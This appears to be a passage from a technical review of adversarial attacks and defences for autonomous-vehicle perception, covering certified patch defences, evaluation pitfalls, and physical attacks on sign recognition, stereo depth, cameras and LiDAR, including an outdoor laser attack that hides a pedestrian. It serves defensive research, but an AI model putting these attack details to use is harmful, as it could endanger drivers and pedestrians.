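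Smoothing is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a shortcut that reduces the number of passes through the network from 2,000 to 51, but the ImageNet results showing that reduction are for changes of length 0.14, and the shortcut certifies somewhat fewer images.

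### Guarantees against a patch

For stickers, a different proof uses the fact that a patch is confined to one place. If the system covers the patch with a blank square, the attacker's pixels are gone. The system doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries every position. Saxena and colleagues tested this method, called PatchCleanser, on traffic signs of 128 × 128 pixels. They used 36 masks of 38 × 38 pixels, arranged in a 6 × 6 grid so that any 20 × 20 patch lies entirely under at least one of them. The system then works as follows:

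1. It classifies the image once under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the minority label stays the same throughout, the system outputs it.
3. If no minority label passes, the system outputs the majority label.

To certify a clean test image, the team classifies it under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, 666 versions in total. If all 666 labels are correct, no patch up to 20 × 20 pixels can change the system's output for that image.

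This works because one mask, M, always covers the patch. With M applied, the patched and clean images are identical, so the label is correct. If all 36 labels agree in step 1, they are all correct. A wrong minority label cannot pass step 2, because adding M as the second mask removes the patch and restores the correct label. If the wrong label has the majority, the correct label from M is in the minority. That label stays correct under every second mask, so the system outputs it.

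The guarantee holds for a single square patch of limited size. In an image that just fits a 60 cm sign, 20 pixels correspond to about 9 cm. The guarantee does not cover two separate stickers or one larger one. The certificate also applies to test images that the team knows to be clean. On the road, the system cannot determine whether an image belongs to the certified group.

With an ordinary sign classifier, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of 2,000 test images, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. They then trained the classifier on images covered by pairs of the same masks, and the certified share rose to 60.0%. With the defence, the retrained classifier labelled 93.7% of clean signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary classifier without the defence. Against digital patches it scored 85.7%, while the ordinary classifier scored 76.6%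 without the defence and 74.6% with it. Adding masking without retraining could therefore make a system slightly worse. The patches in this test targeted the undefended models, so the certified 60.0% is more reliable than the 85.7%.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). *CertMask* (2025) reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy for a later masking method, also against a 2% patch. Delay is the main obstacle to using PatchCleanser in a vehicle, because it needs between 36 and 666 passes per sign. If each pass takes one millisecond, that adds up to between 36 and 666 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between pictures from a camera running at 30 frames a second.

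### A comparison on driving software

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several uncertified defences on two driving tasks. YOLOv8 had to find stop signs in photographs, and the model inside OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, had to estimate the distance to the car ahead in recorded video. The attacks included random noise, the one-step fast gradient sign method, a stronger multi-step method called Auto-PGD, and methods that optimise a patch. In the video, the attacker altered only the area showing the car ahead.

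The table gives the average distance error under Auto-PGD, relative to the model's estimate on the unaltered video. A positive error means the car ahead appears farther away than it is. The stop-sign score is mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, under the fast gradient sign method. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

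| Defence | Distance error within 20 m | Distance error at 60–80 m | Stop-sign score | Added delay per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 72.65 | None |
| Median blur | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 85.49 | About 20 ms |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | 74.04 | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 75.58 | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 88.63 | None |
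| Diffusion-based repair | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 97.81 | 1–2 s |

Without a defence, a car less than 20 metres ahead appeared 34 metres farther away than it was, which could stop the software from braking. Random resizing largely corrected that error but made distant cars appear more than 20 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. Diffusion-based repair had the best results at close range and on stop signs, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres in the time it takes to repair one image.

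Chen and colleagues favour adversarial training, mainly because it adds no delay. The results depended heavily on which attacks they used in training. A YOLOv8 model trained only on sticker-like attacks scored 40.78 against the fast gradient sign method, while the undefended model scored 72.65. Under random noise, the model trained on mixed attacks placed cars at 60–80 metres about 43 metres too close. Chen and colleagues interpret this error as a general loss of accuracy at long range, but under the other three attacks the same model was off by at most 1.5 metres at that distance, so the cause remains unclear.

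These figures probably overstate how well the defences work. The team didn't adapt the attacks to each defence, so the table shows how the defences perform against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

### Why published defences failed

Few defences survive an adaptive attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that other researchers circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and that a later team broke thirteen more from 2018 to 2020. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when more than 50 defended models were re-tested with AutoAttack, the robustness of most was more than ten percentage points lower than originally claimed.

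When a defence only appears to work, the most common cause is that it hides the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a step that rounds pixel values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow and fails. The damaging images still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation.

The simplest approximation treats the cleaning step as if it left its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works on blurring and compression because they change a picture little, but works poorly on diffusion models because they change it a lot. A tester who uses the approximation on a diffusion-based cleaner will therefore overestimate how well the cleaner resists attack. In tests by Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure kept 32.81% accuracy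 under the approximate attack and 17.19% under the exact one.

Software errors can have the same effect. A cleaner called MimicDiffusion generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%, but the attack had no meaningful gradient to follow, because standard software does not compute the necessary second-order gradients unless the programmer switches them on. When Kassis and colleagues corrected this and cleaned each image 128 times, 2.73% of the images were classified correctly after every cleaning.

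### A test that would expose a false result

The following procedure would have caught most of these failures.

1. State the claim in numbers: the kind of change, its maximum size, what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets.
2. Attack the complete system, including any cleaning and detection, and calculate gradients through every step. Where a step has no useful gradient, use an approximation and check how closely it matches the real step.
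3. If the defence is random, average the gradients over many random draws, as attackers do for printed objects. Then run each attacked image many times. If the real attacker can retry, count a single wrong answer as a success for the attacker.
4. Compare attacks of the same size. A multi-step attack should do more damage than a one-step attack, and both should do more than random noise. A white-box attack should beat a transfer attack. As the size limit grows, accuracy should fall towards zero. If any of these fails, suspect the attack before crediting the defence.
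5. Add steps and fresh random starts until accuracy stops falling.
6. Try changes outside the claim, such as smooth distortions and patches, to learn where the protection ends.
7. Report robust accuracy together with accuracy on unaltered images, delay on the product's own hardware, and the number of test images.

The fourth step raises a question about the stop-sign results of Chen and colleagues. The undefended YOLOv8 model scored 95.09 under Auto-PGD but only 70.49 under random noise. Unless the noise was much larger than the Auto-PGD perturbation, the supposedly strongest attack was not working properly on the detector, and a high score against it is weak evidence that a defence works.

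Thorough tests of slow defences take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that an attack on a diffusion-based cleaner processed 16 images a day on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, testing 256 images, the number Kassis and colleagues used per dataset, would take 16 days on one GPU, and the result would still be uncertain by several percentage points. Researchers have begun to automate attack design. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark for AI systems that try to break published defences on their own. Attackers can use the same tools, so a team should not count on its defence being too obscure for anyone to study.

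## Cameras in cars

Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use cameras to read traffic signs, find lane lines and estimate the distance to obstacles. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* that the camera is often the only source of information about signs and lanes. If it makes an error, there may be no other sensor to correct it. A result from testing the model alone may not hold for the whole car, so testers have to examine the finished function as well.

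### How to test a camera function

| Function | Errors to look for | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | The car misses a real sign, misreads it, or reports a sign that does not exist | The sign the car displays or obeys at the moment it has to react |
| Lane detection | Lane lines appear in the wrong place, or where there are none | The gap between the detected lane and the surveyed one |
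| Distance estimation | An obstacle seems too near or too far, vanishes, or appears from nowhere | The difference from an independent measurement, at each distance |

Testers first drive past unaltered signs or markings to find the distance at which the function starts to work. They then repeat the drive with the attack in place, and again with a harmless control such as an ordinary poster of the same size. Each series should cover several distances, angles, speeds and light levels.

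The size of the printed pattern also matters. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches that run around the edge of a traffic sign and reports that they succeeded less often as the camera moved away. The test signs were printed on A4 paper, about a third as wide as a 60 cm road sign. An A4 sign at 10 metres appears as wide as a full-size one at nearly 30, so the test distances do not correspond to distances on a road.

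Tests of distance estimation need a reference that does not depend on the cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports tests in which researchers drove a small ground vehicle towards printed patches and collected about 144 image pairs per test. They had no separate depth sensor, so they estimated the "true" distances from the images. A LiDAR unit or laser rangefinder would have given a more reliable reference.

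A few test runs are weak evidence of how often an attack works. If an attack fails in all three runs, its real success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, testers need 59 failures in a row.

### Stickers, posters and light on signs

A hiding attack stops a car from detecting a real sign, a false-sign attack makes it detect one that isn't there, and an altering attack makes it read one sign as another. Researchers demonstrated these attacks between 2017 and 2022, mostly on research models. Three of them matter for later tests on cars: RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations, 2018), SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing", 2019) and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes", 2022). All three can hide a sign by adding printed patterns to its surface. Only the FTE paper also tested its attack on a commercial car, a single model that it did not identify.

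An attacker can project a pattern onto a sign instead of printing it, as researchers did in 2021. The attacker can switch the projection on for one passing car and leave no trace, but bright daylight washes it out and bystanders can see it.

Near-infrared light can fool a camera without being visible to people. Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while typical camera sensors respond up to about 1,000 and record the extra light as red, purple or magenta. Kühr and colleagues mounted a spinning display of infrared lights on two kinds of traffic sign and fooled sign classifiers from up to 20 metres away. The camera's exposure has to last for at least one turn of the display, so the attack works mainly at dawn or at night. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that projects infrared patterns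 with equipment costing less than $50, and reports that it also works in bright conditions.

Such infrared attacks only work on cameras without an infrared cut-off filter, which blocks infrared light before it reaches the sensor. Fitting a filter removes this vulnerability with little extra computing, but some driver-assistance cameras omit it on purpose to see better at night. For those cameras, Zimmer and colleagues offer a software detector with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%.

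### Patterns on the road

Attacks on lane detection similarly change how the road surface looks. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists earlier methods: subtle markings, printed patches, shadows, tyre marks, and lanes projected from drones or digital billboards. Shadows work only at certain times of day and in certain weather. In the best-known demonstration, Sato and colleagues used a patch on the road to make an automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane faster than a driver could react, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026).

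According to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), an adversarial road patch changes either the lane lines that the model outputs or the curve that it sets for the car to follow. Only some patches cause errors that lead to unsafe driving, so the researchers tested safeguards by inserting such errors directly into the model's output instead of using patches. This makes the tests repeatable but does not show how often a real patch would cause these errors.

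Patterns on the road can also make a camera-based detector report an object that does not exist. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) demonstrates this with posters that look like road surface. Wrinkling or partly covering the posters usually only shifted the false object. The attack was more sensitive to anything that changed the overall colour, such as lighting, reflections or an inexact print. The researchers did not test it in rain or at night, when they expect it to work poorly.

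An attacker who can poison the training data may be able to use an everyday object as the trigger instead of an unusual pattern. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), ordinary traffic cones set off a backdoor in 57% of 100 photographs taken on closed roads.

None of these studies compares lane keeping across several cars on sale, so it is unclear how common the weakness is in commercial products.

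### Interference with the camera

An attacker can also aim light at the camera instead of at the scene. Strong, steady light overexposes the whole picture. Flickering light exploits the rolling shutter, which reads an image row by row. If the light changes between rows, the picture shows stripes that can hide objects or change the apparent colour of a traffic light.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which many cameras use to keep both bright and dark areas visible. The camera takes several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merges them. This works only if the lighting stays constant during the sequence. An attacker's pulsed light reaches some exposures more than others, and the merged picture can come out too dark even though the attacker has added light.

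The researchers compared the pulses with steady light and with flashes at random frequencies. On a home security camera, the pulses triggered the built-in low-visibility response in all ten runs, and neither control ever did. The researchers also tested a parked comma 3X, the device that runs Comma.ai's OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames. The planned path also disappeared from the display, though the test could not show which part of the software was responsible.

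The attack needs a clear line to the camera and works best in the dark, at short range and almost head-on, conditions that are hard to maintain against a moving car. As a defence, Domeke and colleagues compare the exposures before merging them and discard any that is inconsistent with the others. In a simulated night scene, this caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases without rejecting a clean one. Car makers cannot simply add such a check to their software, because the merging often happens inside the camera supplier's processing chip.

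### Four commercial cars and three published attacks

The most informative test of sign recognition in cars on sale comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the February 2025 NDSS security conference by a team led from the University of California, Irvine. The team tried the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. It chose these attacks because each had already hidden signs from recognition models other than the one it was made for. To protect the manufacturers, the team named five car models without revealing which four it had tested.

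All the attacks were transfer attacks, which the team built against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Nobody had published code for the three attacks, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5% for RP2 (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%), so the later results are unlikely to be due to poor reproduction.

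Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs. These five pairs of car and sign, with three attacks and two source detectors, made 30 combinations. The team drove past each sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked | Remembers signs |
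|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 failed in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer attacks on research models. FTE had the highest published transfer rate (89.8%) but failed in every run.

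Only two combinations worked, RP2 built against Faster R-CNN and SIB built against YOLOv5. Both succeeded in all three runs on C2's stop-sign function. RP2's published transfer rate was only 18.9%, so a low average on research models does not mean a particular car is safe, and a manufacturer has to test its own product.

### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues then investigated why so many attacks failed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present every time. Ordinary object tracking drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

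Memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a car can detect a sign from a distance *d*, drives at speed *v*, and needs a time *t* to memorise the sign. The approach then contains

*m* = *d* / (*v* · *t*)

segments, each long enough for the car to store the sign. Let *x* be the attack's success rate in each segment. If the segments are independent, a hiding attack must succeed in all of them:

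*P*(hidden) = *x* · *x* · … · *x* = *xᵐ*

A false-sign attack needs to succeed only once. It fails only if it fails in every segment, which has probability (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*, so

*P*(false sign) = 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*

If an attack has an independent chance *x* = 0.5 of succeeding in each of *m* = 5 segments, hiding a sign works 3.1% of the time and creating a false one works 96.9% of the time. Averaging over single frames would give 50% for both. At equal *x*, creating a false sign is never harder than hiding a real one, because hiding requires success in every segment and a false sign requires it in at least one.

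In practice the success rate varies with distance, so Wang and colleagues multiply the separate rates. They measured how often RP2 hid a printed stop sign from a detector that the attacker fully knew:

| Distance | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with the sign hidden | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 56.8% |

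Between 5 and 10 metres, the detector found the sign in nine frames out of ten. If a car needs 5 metres of travel to memorise a sign, the attack has to get through all six bands:

0.418 × 0.100 × 0.238 × 0.654 × 0.999 × 1 ≈ 0.0065

This is a success rate of 0.65%. If the car needs 15 metres, there are only two segments, with average rates of 25.2% and 88.4%, and the success rate is about 22%. Wang and colleagues averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second, and got 6.6%. By the same method, SIB fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

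The measure can also reverse which attack ranks higher. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, SIB's hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as its false-sign attack. When the calculation includes memory, the false-sign attack succeeds 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%.

The formulas are only a model of the cars' behaviour, since nobody outside the companies has seen the software. They treat the share of frames in which an attack works as the probability that it hides the sign for a whole segment. They also assume that segments are independent, although a pattern that fails in one view with glare will probably fail in the next.

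Sign memory cannot explain all the failures. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, and both successful attacks were against C2, which has it. Map data does not explain them either, because the team put the signs on the roof of a parking structure, where no map would list them. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably also matter.

The test conditions further limit the result, because the team drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and made only three runs per combination. The low speed helps the car by giving it more time to detect the sign. If a car can see a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise it, an attack with a 90% success rate per segment hides the sign 24% of the time at 5 mph but 79% of the time at 30 mph. With so few runs, a combination that always failed might work fairly often in a longer test, and one that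 always worked might sometimes fail.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, including one they did not test, and treated all of a brand's models alike, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate.

### False signs made with image generators

If memory makes false signs more effective, attackers have reason to use them. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that creates such signs with a text-to-image generator. DiffSign searches for an image that a detector classifies as a chosen sign but that people see as graffiti or an advertisement. It exploits the fact that people depend heavily on a sign's text, while detectors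 depend more on its shape and colour.

The researchers printed the images as posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. Detectors reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. They reported the false 5 km/h limit in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The rate for the false stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. Even at the night rate, the formula gives a 96.1% chance that a car with sign memory stores the false stop sign, assuming five independent segments.

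The researchers then drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times per arrangement, and the false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the DiffSign images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual one. But only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so the posters were not especially discreet.

This is strong evidence that an attacker can make false signs appear on the dashboard of a commercial car without knowing anything about its software. It covers only two cars, two kinds of sign and one sunny afternoon, and a sign on the display does not prove that the car would brake.

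Ma and colleagues also tried defences that search the image for adversarial patches. The most effective, NutNet, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of real signs but left the attack's success rate at 83%. Both look for unnatural patterns, but images from a generator look natural. A third defence, ContraNet, checks whether an image's content matches the label. It caught false signs without text but missed those with text.

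### Distance and repeated patterns

Some cars, drones and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

distance = focal length in pixels × spacing of the lenses ÷ shift in pixels

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 30 pixels between the left and right pictures means an object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, a stripe in the left picture matches the stripes next to the correct one in the right picture almost as well as the correct one itself. Matching the wrong stripe could give a shift of 20 pixels, which places the object at 15 metres, or 40 pixels, which places it at 7.5 metres.

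Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues found in *Illusion of Depth* (2026) that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. They traced the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. The weakness affected two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of those cameras, the ZED2, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking.

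The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to trick a vehicle's AI. Regular structures such as fences can cause the same error by accident. Manufacturers therefore have a safety reason to fix the problem even if they expect no attacks.

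Earlier results suggest that the details of the pattern matter. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern had almost no effect, and the model estimated a distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The patch worked only after the gaps between the repeats were optimised. A product that copes with one striped poster may therefore fail on stripes of another width, so a test should vary the spacing.

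Other attacks on depth estimation date back to at least 2021, when *DoubleStar* described how two light sources, each brighter in one lens than in the other, can make stereo software match them as a single nearby object. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes covering a whole vehicle in a pattern to mislead software that judges distance from a single camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a similar covering to blend a vehicle into its background in stereo images.

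The Florida team found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step. When several shifts score almost equally well, the software can detect the ambiguity and suppress the false depth. Comparing stereo with a single-camera estimate is a less reliable defence. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* that flat artwork that looks three-dimensional fooled both kinds of software, so the two methods can agree and both be wrong.

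### Which safeguards help with signs

Sign memory is a useful defence against hiding attacks, although manufacturers probably introduced it for convenience. It makes false signs more dangerous for the same reason. A car can reduce that danger by waiting for several consistent detections before it stores a sign, but this makes real signs easier to hide. With *x* = 0.5 and five segments, the balance shifts as follows:

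| Detections needed before the car stores a sign | Hiding attack succeeds | False-sign attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.8% | 81.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% |

Requiring consistency over time is therefore a trade-off, and the right setting depends on which error is worse for a given sign. The requirement works best against brief or short-range attacks, such as a sign that a projector shows for a fraction of a second. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the false stop sign from SIB, the older attack, took effect only within about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from 30 metres, so a duration rule would stop SIB more easily.

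A map check compares the detected sign with the signs or speed limits stored for that road. It could reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway and alert the car to a stop sign that a sticker has hidden. It fails where the map is out of date, and a car that always followed its map over its camera would ignore real temporary limits at roadworks. Wang and colleagues found sign-recognition cameras in 13 of the 15 best-selling US brands, and for 12 of those they found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the car combines the camera with other sources. Buyers and regulators should ask whether a car does this, and test it on both mapped and unmapped roads.

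A better classifier can help if the car still detects the sign but misreads it. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) presents LAMDA, a method that trains classifiers with help from a model that describes images in words. During training, LAMDA moves the features of each image closer to a description such as "octagonal red sign". The car runs only the finished classifier, so the method adds no delay, and there is no language model that commands written on a sign could influence.

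On the German traffic sign benchmark, LAMDA raised one network's accuracy from 61.4% to 73.9% under artificial shadows and from 50.4% to 54.8% under printed patches. It improved results for every attack and network tested, while each of the nine other defences made results worse in at least one case. The comparison did not include adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered signs was 99.99% for all four network designs, which is unusually high and uniform, so other researchers should try to reproduce it.

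In a physical test, the researchers put RP2 patches on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four LAMDA classifiers read 12 of the 16 views correctly, compared with 6 of 16 for ordinary classifiers. All the views show the same sign from at most 4.58 metres away, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. The patches were also designed to fool other models, and the researchers left adaptive attacks, which would target LAMDA itself, to future work. LAMDA needs few enough resources to be worth trying, but nobody yet knows how it performs against adaptive attacks or at the distances where a driver needs to read a sign.

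## LiDAR, radar and the combining of sensors

LiDAR and radar send out their own signals and measure distance from the echoes. They work in the dark, and the printed patterns that mislead cameras generally do not affect their distance measurements. To deceive them, an attacker has to send a false signal, drown out the real echo or redirect the beam.

### How LiDAR and radar measure distance

The most common type of LiDAR sends out a short laser pulse and times the echo. The distance to the object is

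*d* = *c* · *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between pulse and echo. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. Light covers 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of delay stands for 15 cm of distance. The echo from a car 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds early, the LiDAR places the car at 15 metres, which is 15 metres too near. The sensor repeats the measurement at many angles to build a point cloud, a 3D set of points in which software looks for objects.

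Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that a basic LiDAR treats any light that arrives while it waits for an echo as a possible echo. A false pulse therefore only has to be stronger than the real echo to pass for it.

Car radar usually sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference *f* between the two gives the distance:

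*d* = *c* · *f* / (2 · *S*)

Here *S* is the rate at which the frequency rises. If it rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond and the echo's frequency is 2 megahertz behind the outgoing signal's, the object is 10 metres away. The radar measures the object's speed from changes in the echo between successive chirps. An attacker who transmits a matching chirp with slightly different timing creates an echo at a false distance.

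In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, including radar attacks that create phantom obstacles, hide real vehicles or change their apparent speed. Only seven of the studies target radar alone, compared with 17 each for cameras and LiDAR.

### Adding objects and removing them

An injection attack makes a LiDAR detect an object that does not exist. An attacker who records the LiDAR's pulses and sends them back can only create objects farther away than the attacker, because the copy arrives late. To create a nearer object, the attacker has to send a pulse before the LiDAR's own light arrives, which requires predicting when and in which direction the LiDAR will fire. This is possible with older LiDARs, which scan in a fixed pattern. Injected points can also mislead software that locates a vehicle by matching LiDAR scans, as Nagata, Koide and colleagues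 showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026).

A removal attack hides a real object. One method replaces the object's points with false ones so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discards them. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) used this method in *You Can't See Me* to remove 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of attempts on a moving vehicle, but the vehicle travelled at no more than 5 km/h. A newer method, high-frequency removal, sends rapid pulses to the receiver, so that nearly every measurement picks up a false pulse instead of the real echo and the object's points scatter at random. The attacker does not need to predict the LiDAR's timing.

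As with traffic signs, an attacker may need to make a false object appear only briefly, but has to keep a real one hidden until the car can no longer stop. *SoK* (2025), another review of sensor attacks, traces how hiding an object leads to a collision. The attack must continue as the car gets close, and the car must rely mainly on LiDAR when it combines its sensors.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprinting

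Two features of newer LiDARs hinder these attacks, although manufacturers introduced them to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other. The first is random pulse timing, in which the sensor varies when it fires so that an attacker cannot predict the next pulse. If the firing time varies by 200 nanoseconds, false points aimed at one spot scatter over 30 metres. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine LiDAR models. None of the three from 2016–2017 randomises its timing, but five of the six newer ones do.

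Random timing does not stop high-frequency removal, which needs no prediction. Pulse fingerprinting helps more. The LiDAR sends pulses in pairs, varies the interval within each pair, and accepts an echo only if its interval matches. Rapid attack pulses can still match by chance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, another paper from the February 2025 NDSS conference, model the probability as

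*P*(match) = min(1, *T*ₜₒₗ / *T*ₐ)

where *T*ₜₒₗ is the timing error that the LiDAR tolerates and *T*ₐ is the interval between attack pulses. With a tolerance of 50 nanoseconds and attack pulses 1,000 nanoseconds apart, 5% of measurements match. If the attack pulses are closer together than the tolerance, all of them do.

A laser that fires faster overheats and loses power, which limits the attacker. Sato and colleagues reduced this problem by firing at the highest rate only while the LiDAR scans the target. In an indoor test at close range, this adaptive attack removed at least 96% of the points in a 20° sector from two LiDARs with fingerprinting, while the ordinary version removed at most about 20%. Wider sectors give the laser less time to cool. Across a 60° sector, the adaptive attack removed 90% of the points from the Hesai AT128 but only 38% from the Hesai XT32.

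A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses per measurement. Sending twice as many pulses at full strength doubles the average laser power, which may harm people's eyes. If the manufacturer instead halves the strength of each pulse, the range falls to about 71%, or 141 metres instead of 200, because the echo from a surface that fills the beam weakens with the square of the distance.

Nonaka and colleagues offer a way around this limit with a chip that randomly varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval between them. It accepts an echo only if the measured interval and strength ratio are both close to the values it sent. Distance weakens both pulses equally, so a real echo keeps the same ratio. In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, a high-frequency removal attack made every measurement fail without the strength check, while 73% were correct with it.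 However, the researchers worked indoors and applied the check afterwards, to recordings from two scans at different laser power, and the chip has not yet run it in real time.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues also tested their laser outdoors. An infrared camera tracked the light from an approaching car's LiDAR, and a motor kept the attack laser pointed at the sensor from about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood 10 metres from the attack device. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with and without the attack.

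| Distance from car to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attack | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

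The Livox Horizon randomises its timing, but the team did not identify fingerprinting in it. Against this LiDAR, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h. A car that needs half a second to react travels another 8 metres before braking, so hiding the pedestrian until the car is 28 metres away would be enough to cause a collision.

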